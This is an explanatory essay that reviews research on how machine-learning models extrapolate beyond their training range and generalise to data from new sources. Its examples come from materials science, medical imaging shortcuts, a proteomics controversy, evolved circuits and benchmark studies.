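
Decision trees are among the most popular learners for tables of data. A tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions such as "is the speed above 3.5?" and predicts the average output of the training examples in the same group. In a fully grown tree trained on the original five braking readings, speeds of 4, 10 and 1,000 get the same answers, so the tree predicts 16 for all three.

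Each tree in a random forest trains on a random resample of the training set, which makes the forest's average prediction at speed 10 slightly worse. In about a third of the resamples (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), all five draws miss the reading at speed 4, and the trees trained on those resamples predict 9 or less. A large forest therefore predicts about 13.3.

Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, add up many trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The sum can exceed every target value in the training set if features combine in a new way. For example, if one tree adds 10 for fast cars and another adds 5 for heavy cars, the model predicts 15 for a fast, heavy car even if the training set has no such car. But the prediction stays constant as speed alone rises beyond the highest speed in the training set.

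*AI-Driven Discovery of High-Temperature Superconductors via Materials Genome Initiative and High-Throughput Screening* (2025) reports a test of extrapolation on superconductors, which carry current without resistance below a critical temperature. The models trained on the 90 per cent of materials with critical temperatures below 89 kelvin, then predicted the rest. The typical error was 38.1 kelvin for a random forest, 37.3 for XGBoost and 36.3 for a method that fits a smooth formula. Always answering 89 kelvin would probably have done better than any of them, because the record at normal pressure is only about 135 kelvin and most of the other test materials are well below it.

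One remedy is to fit a straight line in each group instead of taking an average. Numata and Tanaka (2020), in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees*, tried this on the solubility of 1,290 compounds in water. A support vector machine that learned the boundary of the training data placed about 80 of the 387 test compounds in each split outside it.

| Method | Average error inside | Average error outside |
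|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Support vector regression | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Trees with straight lines | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Extra trees (a variant of random forests) | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Extra trees did as well as any method outside the region, although they can't predict values beyond the range in their training data. This limit didn't often matter, because a compound with an unusual structure can still have an ordinary solubility. Fitting straight lines clearly helped with one compound, a chlorinated chemical less soluble than anything in the training set. Solubility fell in similar compounds as the number of chlorine atoms rose, and the lines continued that trend. The limit on trees therefore matters more when the output is outside the training range than when only the inputs are.

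### Leaving out a whole family

Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018) proposed leave-one-cluster-out tests because materials data sets often contain many variants of a few parent compounds. If the training set includes one copper-based superconductor, a model can predict all the related ones well by looking up that compound's value. To run the test, an algorithm sorts the materials into k groups with similar features. The learner trains on all but one group and predicts the one left out, and the experimenter repeats this for every group and for each k from 2 to 10.

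One of the materials was yttrium barium copper oxide, which superconducts at up to about 93 kelvin. The model predicted a high critical temperature for it when the data were split randomly, but predicted that it would be a below-average superconductor when the copper-based family was left out of training.

Meredig and his co-authors measured the correlation between predicted and true values, which is 1 if the two rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

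| Data set | Held back | Random forest | Nearest neighbour | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | random cases | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Superconductors | a cluster | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Thermoelectrics | random cases | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Thermoelectrics | a cluster | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Steel strength | random cases | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Steel strength | a cluster | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.41 |

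Every method did much worse on the held-back clusters, and the drop was generally larger than the differences between methods. For superconductors, the forest did worse than copying the nearest training example, so whatever else it had learned didn't help it predict a new family. The rankings are less certain than the drop, because results varied widely with the number of clusters, especially for steel.

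Leave-one-cluster-out tests can also exaggerate the difficulty of extrapolation. *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (2022) points out that clusters can differ greatly in size. If 900 of 1,000 materials are in one cluster, leaving it out means training on only 100, and a low score may be due to the small training set rather than the new region.

Meredig and colleagues concluded that models are more useful for choosing the next experiment than for identifying the best materials in one step. They cite simulations in which repeatedly testing the material with the most uncertain prediction found the copper-based superconductors sooner than an unguided search did. *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (2022) combined predictions with laboratory work. Its model was far less accurate on held-out clusters than on random splits,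 but the researchers still made a sample with a comparatively strong superconducting signal.

### Black boxes against one-line formulas

*Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) compared black boxes with much simpler models on nine data sets, six about materials and molecules and three about fish, abalone and aircraft noise. The black boxes were random forests and neural networks that used all the features. The simple model was a straight line based on a single engineered feature. A program built that feature by multiplying two to five of the original features, raised to various powers or converted to logarithms. It tried 500,000 random combinations and kept the one that correlated best with the output on a separate validation set.

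They divided each typical error by the spread of the true values, so always predicting the average of the test set would score 1.

| Held back | Black boxes | One-feature line | Comparisons won by black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 0.33 | 0.67 | 87% |
| Clusters | 0.77 | 0.81 | 60% |

Outside the range of their training data, black-box models lose nearly all of their advantage over simple linear models, mainly because their error more than doubles. The linear models' error rises by about a fifth. On new clusters, neither kind of model does much better than guessing the average.

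The study's design somewhat favored the simple lines. In the cluster tests, the validation set was a separate cluster, so the program chose each feature using outputs from a region the black boxes never trained on. The black boxes also ran with default settings. A fairer comparison might have given the black boxes a larger lead, but the study is still good evidence that a large lead on a random split is a poor guide to the lead elsewhere.

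The best method also depended on the data. For the weight of fish, the simple line almost always predicted best on held-back clusters. Its best feature was the square of one length, multiplied by the logarithm of the width and by the square root of a ratio between height and another length. Weight depends on volume, so a product of body measurements is close to the right form for large fish as well as small ones.

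### Sorted from low to high

Drug chemists often want a molecule with a higher value of some property than any they have measured. In *Limits of Prediction for Machine Learning in Drug Discovery*, von Korff and Sander (2022) imitated this with molecules made by randomly removing atoms from three well-known drugs. They calculated each molecule's weight, its number of carbon atoms with four neighbours, and a measure of how it divides between an oily liquid and water. In each list of about 300 molecules, a learner trained on the first 20 per cent and predicted the next 10 per cent, which then joined the training set for the next round. The test values lay within the training range when the lists were shuffled, and always outside it when they were sorted.

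Across 243 data sets, von Korff and Sander counted how often each method was among the three best.

| Method | Shuffled | Low to high | High to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial least squares (linear) | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| The same, with transformed outputs | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Gaussian process | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Support vector regression | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Random forest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

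Support vector regression did better than forests and nearest neighbours overall, but much worse than the linear method outside the training range. It used a Gaussian kernel, whose predictions return to a constant far from the data. The linear method's assumption was right for this task, since a molecule's weight is the sum of the weights of its atoms. In Numata and Tanaka's solubility tests, where the relation isn't as simple, linear regression had the largest error outside the training region.

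No method could extrapolate the oil-and-water measure below the range of its training data, although this measure is also a sum of contributions from atoms. Part of the problem may be that von Korff and Sander used relative errors. The measure's values pass through zero, and near zero even a small mistake gives a large relative error.

A kernel method can do well if the new cases are not too far from the training data. *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modeling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters* held back the largest clusters of sulphuric acid and water molecules from training and predicted their energies. Kernel regression had an average error of 0.63 kilocalories per mole, compared with 1.63 for the best nearest-neighbour method. The study attributes most of the gap to nearest neighbours needing more data, since both methods improved at a similar rate as the training set grew.

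### Finding the record-breakers

Someone searching for an exceptional material may only need a model to rank it near the top, not predict its properties exactly. *Can Machine Learning Find Extraordinary Materials?* (2019) tested this for six properties, including stiffness and the ability to conduct heat. The models trained on part of the bottom 99 per cent of materials and had to identify the top 1 per cent. They found about three quarters of these, and usually more than half of their picks were correct.

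Models that only classified materials as exceptional or unexceptional found as many exceptional ones as models that predicted a value, with significantly fewer false alarms. This is evidence that black boxes can find cases beyond their training range, but not that they can predict how far beyond it a material lies.

In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) predicted formation energy, which measures how stable a compound is compared with its separate elements. They took three neural networks that other researchers had trained on molecules attached to surfaces, froze their weights, and used their internal descriptions of a crystal as features for support vector regression. For comparison, they trained one such network end to end, adjusting all its weights on the new task.

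The data covered 9,024 layered compounds, each a host structure with other atoms between its layers, and a collection of alloys. For the alloys, the models trained on the 2018 version of a public database and made predictions for materials added by 2021. The highest energy in the 2018 data was 1.575 electronvolts per atom, while the later data reached 4.416. The table gives typical errors in the same unit.

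| Test | Support vector regression on frozen features | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Layered compounds, random split | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| Layered compounds, new hosts | 0.099 | 0.120 |
| Layered compounds, energies outside the training range | 0.205 | 0.378 |
| Later alloys, energies within the training range | 0.151 | 0.332 |
| Later alloys, energies above the training range | 0.881 | 2.778 |

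The two methods perform almost equally on the random split but very differently on the last test. Over all the later alloys, the new method's error was 0.296, compared with 0.537 for XGBoost and 0.879 for a random forest.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi credit both the features and the simple regression. The evidence for the features is strong. When they gave support vector regression a standard set of hand-designed features instead, its error above the training range rose from 0.881 to 2.262. The evidence for the regression is weaker because they didn't train a new neural network on the same frozen features.

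*Advancing Extrapolative Predictions of Material Properties through Learning to Learn* (2024) comes closer to that comparison. It reports R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On one unfamiliar class of crystals, a network with a linear final stage scored 0.26 and one with a neural final stage scored −0.09, but the results varied too much between runs to be conclusive. On another class, the linear version scored 0.55 and the neural version 0.51. A method trained on many artificial extrapolation tasks did better than both, scoring 0.49 on the first class and 0.61 on the second.

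Sugiura and Mizoguchi's method made its largest errors on new hosts made of graphite or of yttrium and oxygen. Carbon was common in the data, but graphite was the only electrically neutral host and has an unusual kind of bonding. Yttrium was rare among the layered compounds, although the frozen networks had trained on it. The method predicted lithium compounds well, even though lithium was absent from the networks' original training. Lithium was common among the layered compounds.

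### Is the held-back region really outside?

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests in which the training data left out every material with a certain element, from a certain part of the periodic table or with a certain type of crystal symmetry. Most of these tests were easy, though they sound severe. In one large database, a neural network predicted formation energies with an R² above 0.95 for 85 per cent of the left-out elements, and XGBoost did so for 68 per cent.

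To find out why, Li and his co-authors drew two-dimensional maps of how the models represent materials and checked whether test cases fell in areas dense with training examples. When they left magnesium out of the training data, 76 per cent of the test cases fell in these areas. When they left out oxygen, 87 per cent fell outside them, and for those R² was close to zero. Li and colleagues consider predictions for materials with five or more elements to be interpolation, because 92 per cent of these materials lay in well-covered areas. An earlier study had presented such predictions as an emergent ability of large networks.

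More training data helped only within the range the data covered. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials, with hydrogen left out, raised the error on hydrogen compounds fivefold. Random forests were among the weakest methods on random splits, but they were the best or second best for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the hardest elements to predict.

The maps explain less than they seem to, because in many of the tests the trained network produced the description behind the map. The same failure that makes a network misjudge oxygen compounds may also make it place them in an empty area of the map. But the maps do show that a test's name is a poor guide to its difficulty.

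In *MatFold*, Witman and Schindler (2024) apply increasingly strict tests to each model. A random forest that predicted the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface had an average error of 94 millielectronvolts on random splits, 149 when they held out an element, and 219 when they held out types of crystal symmetry. For a neural network that predicted the energy of missing atoms in crystals, holding out elements raised the error to about 2.5 times its value on random splits, much more than holding out symmetries did. Most of the forest's 15 features described elements and few described structure, which is consistent with its larger error on new structures.

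### Assumptions and features

No method in these studies extrapolates best in every case. The linear method did best when the property was a sum over atoms, and a product of measurements did best for fish. A flexible kernel can also extrapolate if it suits the problem, as in Wilson and Adams's forecasts. *Interpolation and extrapolation of global potential energy surfaces for polyatomic systems* (2019) combined simple kernels in Gaussian processes and trained them on 1,500 low-energy arrangements of a small molecule. Most of the models' predictions at higher energies were close to the calculated values.

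The choice of features can matter as much as the choice of learner. One-hot encoding, a common way to describe elements to a neural network, gives each element its own yes-or-no entry. Iron is then no more similar to cobalt than to neon, and the network has no basis for predicting an element it never trained on. In *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, Fu, Omee and Hu (2024) found that describing elements by their physical properties significantly improved predictions outside the training distribution, especially with small training sets. Li and colleagues suspect the same weakness in a language model that took text descriptions of crystals as input. It did well on random splits but was the worst method for most elements left out of training.

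Even a decision tree can extrapolate if the data are described in the right way. If we divide each stopping distance by the square of the speed, every braking reading above speed 0 becomes 1. A tree trained on these ratios also predicts 1 at speed 10, and multiplying by 10² gives a stopping distance of 100. The tree still can't predict a value it never had in training, but the ratio at speed 10 is the same as the ratios it was trained on. The study of sulphuric acid clusters used a related method, in which the models only predicted a correction to a calculation of the energy that takes less computing.

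*Machine-Learning Ice Spectra* tested how the choice of features affected Gaussian processes that predicted vibration frequencies in ice. When the features described only the distance between neighbouring oxygen atoms, the typical error rose from 43 to 59 units on a second data set. When they described the tetrahedron of molecules around each molecule, the error rose only from 20 to 21.

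## Do patterns that humans cannot read hold on data from a new source?

A learner may find a real pattern that no person can see or describe, and the pattern may hold far beyond the data it came from. Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers can train a model on one hospital's data and test it on another's.

A model can also pass every test on data from its own source by using a cue that doesn't predict the outcome elsewhere. Suppose a camera films every braking run, and all the wet-road runs took place on a track with yellow barriers. A network trained on the film could predict a longer stop whenever it detects yellow. It would do well on held-back runs from the same film but fail on a wet road without barriers. A network that had learned to detect the shine of water would do well on both. Since the two networks would score the same on the held-back runs, anyone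 who can't read them would need film from a second track to tell which cue each one uses.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Ophthalmologists can't tell a man's retina from a woman's. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) reports that neural networks trained on photographs from 284,335 patients can. Their AUC (area under the curve) was 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that, given photographs from a randomly chosen man and woman, the networks would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97 per cent of the time.

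The test patients were 12,026 British volunteers from the UK Biobank project and 999 people from an American eye-screening service. The training photographs came from the same two sources, so the result shows that a pattern invisible to experts holds for new people, but it doesn't show whether the pattern holds on data from a new source. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

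In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network on about 174,000 UK Biobank photographs, using a Google service that requires no programming. They then tested it on later UK Biobank photographs and on photographs of 252 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which used a different camera.

| Test photographs | Correct |
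|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 86.5% |
| Moorfields, all patients | 78.6% |
| Moorfields, healthy fovea | 85.4% |
| Moorfields, diseased fovea | 69.4% |

The fovea is the small central area of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. In patients with a healthy fovea, the pattern held almost as well after the change of hospital and camera. Most of the drop in performance came from diseased eyes, which were rare in the training data. However, both groups were British and anonymous, so Korot and colleagues couldn't rule out that some patients were in both. Results also vary between data sets. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports an AUC of only 0.80 for another network on the same task.

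Later studies have looked for the cues. In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) mapped the areas that influenced a network's predictions to find possible differences between men's and women's eyes, then measured those differences in 400 new photographs. The area around the optic disc was slightly darker in men, and their blood vessels branched slightly more.

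These differences are small. The largest, in the number of junctions between vessels, was 0.3 standard deviations. Ranking a random man and woman by that number alone would put them in the right order only about 58 per cent of the time. If all the differences were this size and independent of one another, a model would have to combine about 80 of them to reach an AUC of 0.97. A pattern made up of that many small differences could be real and still have no short description.

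Some of the cues may be present in only one data set. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, altered photographs one feature at a time and recorded how a network's prediction changed. Making the vessels behind the retina more visible pushed the prediction towards "male", although earlier research suggested the opposite. A panel of experts suspected that a peculiarity of the data was responsible, such as a difference in short-sightedness between the men and women in it. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the prediction as elusive.

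### Race from an X-ray

In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do. They trained networks on each of three large American collections and tested them on the other two. The AUC in these tests was between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on the collections and the racial group. For chest CT scans, the AUC fell from 0.96 at the original source to 0.87 and 0.90 at two others.

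Banerjee and colleagues tried to find the cue by testing or removing one candidate at a time. A patient's body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest pixels, which removes information about bone density, left the AUC at 0.96 for Black patients. Blacking out any one-ninth of the image made almost no difference. The networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not recognise them as X-rays. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, the version published in 2022, also reports an AUC of 0.81 for mammograms, compared with 0.61 from breast density and age alone.

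Banerjee and colleagues thought it unlikely that the networks relied on local habits of taking X-rays, because the networks also worked at other hospitals. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarises two later findings that suggest that models may rely on such habits. The view, such as whether the rays enter from the front or the back, contributes a great deal to the prediction. A model can also predict race using only a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey.

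*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that models separate racial groups by how staff took the images, not by anatomy. Its evidence is weaker because it comes from an AI system that describes differences between sets of X-rays. In tests where radiologists had confirmed the right answer, the system's first suggestion scored only 47 per cent.

A model can use hospital practices to predict race at a new hospital if those practices are common. Staff usually take front-to-back X-rays at the bedside, when a patient is too ill to stand. If hospitals across a country admit one racial group more often, the front-to-back view will be a clue to race in all of them. Such a pattern holds at new sources, as the claim requires, but it reflects who is admitted rather than patients' anatomy, and it could reverse elsewhere. Lang and colleagues found a possible example. A high collarbone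 usually indicates a bedside X-ray, and their panel expected it to make a prediction of "Black" more likely, because Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates. In their network it made that prediction less likely, perhaps because White patients made up a larger share of the bedside X-rays in the training data.

### The ovarian-cancer blood test

In 2002, Emanuel Petricoin and colleagues reported in The Lancet that they could detect ovarian cancer from a drop of blood. A mass spectrometer separated the molecules in each sample by their ratio of mass to electric charge and measured the amount at more than 15,000 ratios. A genetic algorithm, which evolves candidate solutions much as genetic programming evolves formulas, then searched for a small set of ratios that distinguished women with cancer from women without it. The best set had five ratios, and nobody knew which molecules they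 represented. On new samples, this set identified all 50 cancers and wrongly flagged 3 of 66 other women.

The team published its data and later added two more sets, one from the same samples on a different type of chip and one from new samples. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) report in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* that readings at just two positions separated the cancers perfectly in the third set. One position was at 2.79, far below the mass of a single amino acid, where the readings are unstable and there should be nothing to find.

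The original team replied that it had mixed cancer and control samples at random, so the difference had to be biological and might come from small molecules that nobody had studied yet. Baggerly and colleagues answered that the team now stated on its website that it had not randomised the third set. In a later set from a more precise machine, the team had run all the healthy samples before any of the cancer samples, and a breakdown had mainly affected the later samples. The team said this order was part of the plan. But if the machine drifts during the day, any reading that drifts with it will appear to detect cancer.

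Another group appeared to confirm the pattern when it chose 18 positions using the second data set and got perfect separation on the third, which it treated as a blind test. Baggerly and colleagues showed that 18 positions chosen at random did almost as well. Also, at 13 of the group's 18 positions, readings that were higher in cancer patients in one set were higher in healthy women in the other, which wouldn't happen with a real marker of cancer.

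The third set came from new samples, but the same laboratory had processed them, so the blind test could not expose faults in the processing. *Serum diagnosis of diffuse large B-cell lymphomas*, published in 2007, lists further possible causes, such as differences in how staff collected and stored the blood. Blood may still contain signs of ovarian cancer. Baggerly and colleagues blame the design of the experiments, not the technology, and say that researchers can avoid such problems by randomising.

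### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-back X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's network.

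Of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 34.2 per cent were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 per cent of the NIH's. As a result, 91 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20 per cent of the other X-rays. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily have done this, because another network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from either source. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

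Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploit such differences by selecting training images so that only the two hospitals' pneumonia rates changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

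The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the network did on new scans from the same hospitals, but it did best on scans from elsewhere when the hospital did not predict the diagnosis at all. This is stronger evidence than the original drop from 0.931, because Zech and colleagues changed the suspected cause and the result changed with it.

The original network had also learned something about pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.805 when tested on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on the NIH alone, where the hospital was no longer a clue. Its AUC of 0.815 at Indiana was no worse than either. Networks trained at a single hospital also had no significant drop at Indiana, though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop.

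*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports better results at outside hospitals after training a network to make predictions that don't depend on the angle an X-ray was taken from. Models often rely on shortcuts like the angle. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, models for detecting COVID-19 also learned which institution an image came from.

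Teachers of machine learning often illustrate this failure with an unverified story about an army's neural network that learned to find tanks in photographs. In the story, the network failed in the field because the photographs with tanks all showed cloudy weather and the others sunshine. Versions disagree about the details, and nobody has produced a report of the experiment. Zech and colleagues documented a cue of the same kind. Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with the colours inverted, so that air looked white. A network could always tell these X-rays from the inpatient wards' X-rays, and the researchers noticed the inversion only when they went through the images by hand.

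### A circuit that worked on one chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to design an electronic circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He tested every candidate on a real chip whose connections software can rearrange, and after several thousand generations one succeeded. It used fewer than 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells and had no clock, which engineers would normally use to measure the length of a wave.

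Thompson could not fully explain how the circuit worked. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit did worse when he disabled them. They presumably influenced the other cells through physical effects that designers try to suppress, such as stray electrical coupling.

The circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. It worked over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius to which the chip had been exposed during evolution, but not beyond it. Circuits evolved this way also tended to fail on other chips of the same model.

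The chip's quirks were the same in every trial, so the search did not penalize circuits that relied on them. Thompson and Paul Layzell later ran each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, and evolution found a circuit that worked across those conditions. They could make the circuit more reliable by varying whatever they didn't want it to depend on, without needing to understand how it worked.

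### Predictive features that people do not perceive

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that image classifiers rely partly on features that people don't notice. Researchers already knew that someone who knows a network's weights could change a photograph of a dog so slightly that people would notice nothing, yet the network would classify it as a frog. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the change adds features that really are correlated with frogs in the data, whereas many researchers had regarded the error as a malfunction.

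The researchers altered every training photograph in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so that a trained network would assign it to the next class on the list, and then labelled it as that class. The dogs still looked like dogs but were now labelled "frog". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified 43.7 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and a network that relied on what people see would have called every dog a frog. When the researchers chose the false labels at random, so that the visible shapes carried no information about the label, accuracy was 63.3 per cent. Ordinary training gives about 95 per cent.

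This is the clearest evidence for the first half of the claim. The features, which people can't see, predict correctly in photographs that the network never trained on. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, and the features could include traces of how the pictures were gathered or shrunk. We can't tell from this experiment whether the features would predict anything in photographs from a new source.

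### A benchmark of changed sources

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of data sets in which the training and test cases come from different real sources, such as hospitals, wildlife cameras, regions of the world or reviewers. In one task, a network examines small patches of lymph-node tissue for tumour cells. It is trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from another. Ordinary training gave 93.2 per cent accuracy on held-back patches from the training hospitals and 70.3 per cent on patches from the new one. Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different colours, which is enough to make a network misclassify patches. Across the data sets, methods designed to find patterns common to all the training sources generally did no better than ordinary training.

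An extended version in 2021 added unlabelled data, often from the new sources, but methods that used it had limited success. Knowledge of the particular problem has helped more. In 2023, Irena Gao and colleagues used the same remedy that Thompson and Layzell had used for circuits. They randomly varied the features that they expected to differ between sources for reasons unrelated to the correct label, such as the colour of the stain, and left the rest unchanged. On three tasks, this improved the best previous results at new sources by 3.2 to 15.2 percentage points.

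In a similar test in 2026, Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose disease from chest X-rays taken at a Boston hospital, then tested them on images from that hospital and from Stanford. They took precautions that earlier studies had recommended, such as using only frontal views and randomly rotating the training images. The AUC fell only from 0.764 on the Boston images to 0.742 on the Stanford images.

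They also tried removing the parts of the image that shouldn't matter. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them seemed harmless in Boston, where the AUC was 0.759, but at Stanford it fell to 0.696. Blacking out creates artificial edges, which the network may have learned to use as a new shortcut. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs gave 0.738 at Stanford, almost as good as the full image, and made race harder to predict there from the network's internal description of the image. Doctors would probably have approved of a network that uses only the lungs, and a test in Boston alone wouldn't have revealed the problem with blacking out the rest.

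### Does it help to read the model?

Korot and colleagues cite a simple model that predicts sex from hand-picked, human-readable features of the retina, such as the angles of the blood vessels. Its AUC was 0.78, well below that of the best networks. But it had data from only 111 photographs, and nobody tested it at a new source, so we don't know whether its performance would have dropped less than theirs. In the tests by Muckley and colleagues, one-feature formulas came close to matching black boxes on new clusters, but mostly because the black boxes did worse there.

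Short models can also rely on artefacts. The ovarian-cancer pattern consisted of only five positions, which made it far simpler than a neural network. But people didn't know why the readings at those positions differed between the two groups, and they couldn't learn this from the pattern itself. The decisive clues came from the order in which the laboratory had run the samples.

Inspecting a model can still reveal a cue that a test on data from a new source would miss. Lang and colleagues found that adding eyeliner to photographs of the outside of the eye made a network more likely to predict low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. The network would score equally well at a second clinic where women wear as much make-up, but not at one that asks patients to remove it.

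Testing a model at a new source therefore matters more than being able to read it, provided that the new source differs in the cue we suspect. The test measures the error directly, including the part that the theoretical bound for a changed source can't estimate without new labels. Reading the model helps us choose which source to test. If we suspect that it relies on eyeliner, we need patients without eyeliner. If we suspect that it relies on which hospital a patient came from, we need a hospital with a different rate of disease.

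Haoran Zhang, an MIT researcher who co-led a 2024 study of bias in medical-image models, advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, which would not have been enough.

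## Can what is learned on one type of data be used on a very different type?

The same learner can estimate house prices, sort proteins into families and recognise handwriting if someone retrains it for each task. Whether a trained model can handle a type of data it never trained on is a separate and much harder question. People who claim that machine learning works on very different data often confuse the two.

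### Retraining the same learner

A support vector machine uses its training examples only through a kernel, a function that scores how similar any two examples are, so the examples don't have to be lists of numbers. For stretches of DNA, a simple kernel counts how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs in each string, multiplies the two counts for each pair, and adds up the products. GATTACA contains GA, AT, TT, TA, AC and CA, while ATTAC contains AT, TT, TA and AC, so their score is 4. ATTAC and GGGCCC have no pairs in common, so they score 0. In 2002 Christina Leslie, Eleazar Eskin and William Noble used a kernel of this kind, which counted short runs of amino acids, to sort proteins into families.

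A molecule is a graph whose points are atoms and whose lines are bonds, so a kernel for molecules can count matching atoms, bonds or longer paths. Ethanol and dimethyl ether consist of the same atoms, but only ethanol has a bond between two carbon atoms, so a kernel that counts bonds can distinguish them while one that counts only atoms can't. The rest of the SVM stays the same, provided that dot products could produce the kernel's scores. But the weights it learned for DNA strings are useless for molecules, so only the procedure carries over.

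In 2014 Manuel Fernández-Delgado and colleagues tested how widely such procedures work by running 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 data sets. On average, the best random forest reached 94.1 per cent of the highest accuracy that any classifier achieved on each data set. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel reached 92.3 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Michael Wainberg and colleagues objected in 2016 that the study lacked a proper held-out test set, which biased its results. The data sets came from many subjects but were all tables of features, so the study provides little evidence about strings, graphs or raw images. Its results are also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over every possible labelling rather than over the problems that people actually collect.

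A newer comparison, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), produced a different ranking. It kept only 51 of 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks, rejecting the rest for reasons such as duplication, leaked answers or the lack of a real prediction task. It compared 16 models, with nearest neighbours as a simple baseline and no SVM. Boosted trees were still strong, but neural networks equalled or beat them when the researchers tuned each network many times and combined the results. On small data sets, the best models had already trained on other tables.

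### Inputs that a trained model can't use

The SVM that predicted whether a car would stop before a wall used the rule 2 − speed/2 − load/2. A ten-second sound recording of the tyres typically contains 441,000 numbers, and none of them is a speed or a load. We could put the first two into the rule, but we would get a meaningless answer. A decision tree that tests whether the speed is above 3.5 has the same problem, and so does the formula y = x².

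The formula becomes useful again if someone can work out the speed from the recording. The hum of a tyre's tread rises in pitch as the wheel turns faster. If the hum is 400 cycles per second at speed 4, then 1,000 cycles per second indicates speed 10, and the formula predicts a distance of 100. The formula doesn't need retraining, but someone has to discover what the two types of data have in common and build a converter between them. Attempts to move a trained model to a new type of data nearly always include such a converter, and it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the converter.

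### Predicting along a dimension that never varied

Ord's hyperpolation is a milder version of this problem. The input already includes the new dimension, but every training example has the same value for it. Ord defines hyperpolation using weighted averages of the training inputs, where the weights sum to 1 but some can be negative. These averages fill the whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that runs through the training inputs. Hyperpolation means predicting outside that space, whereas extrapolation stays within it.

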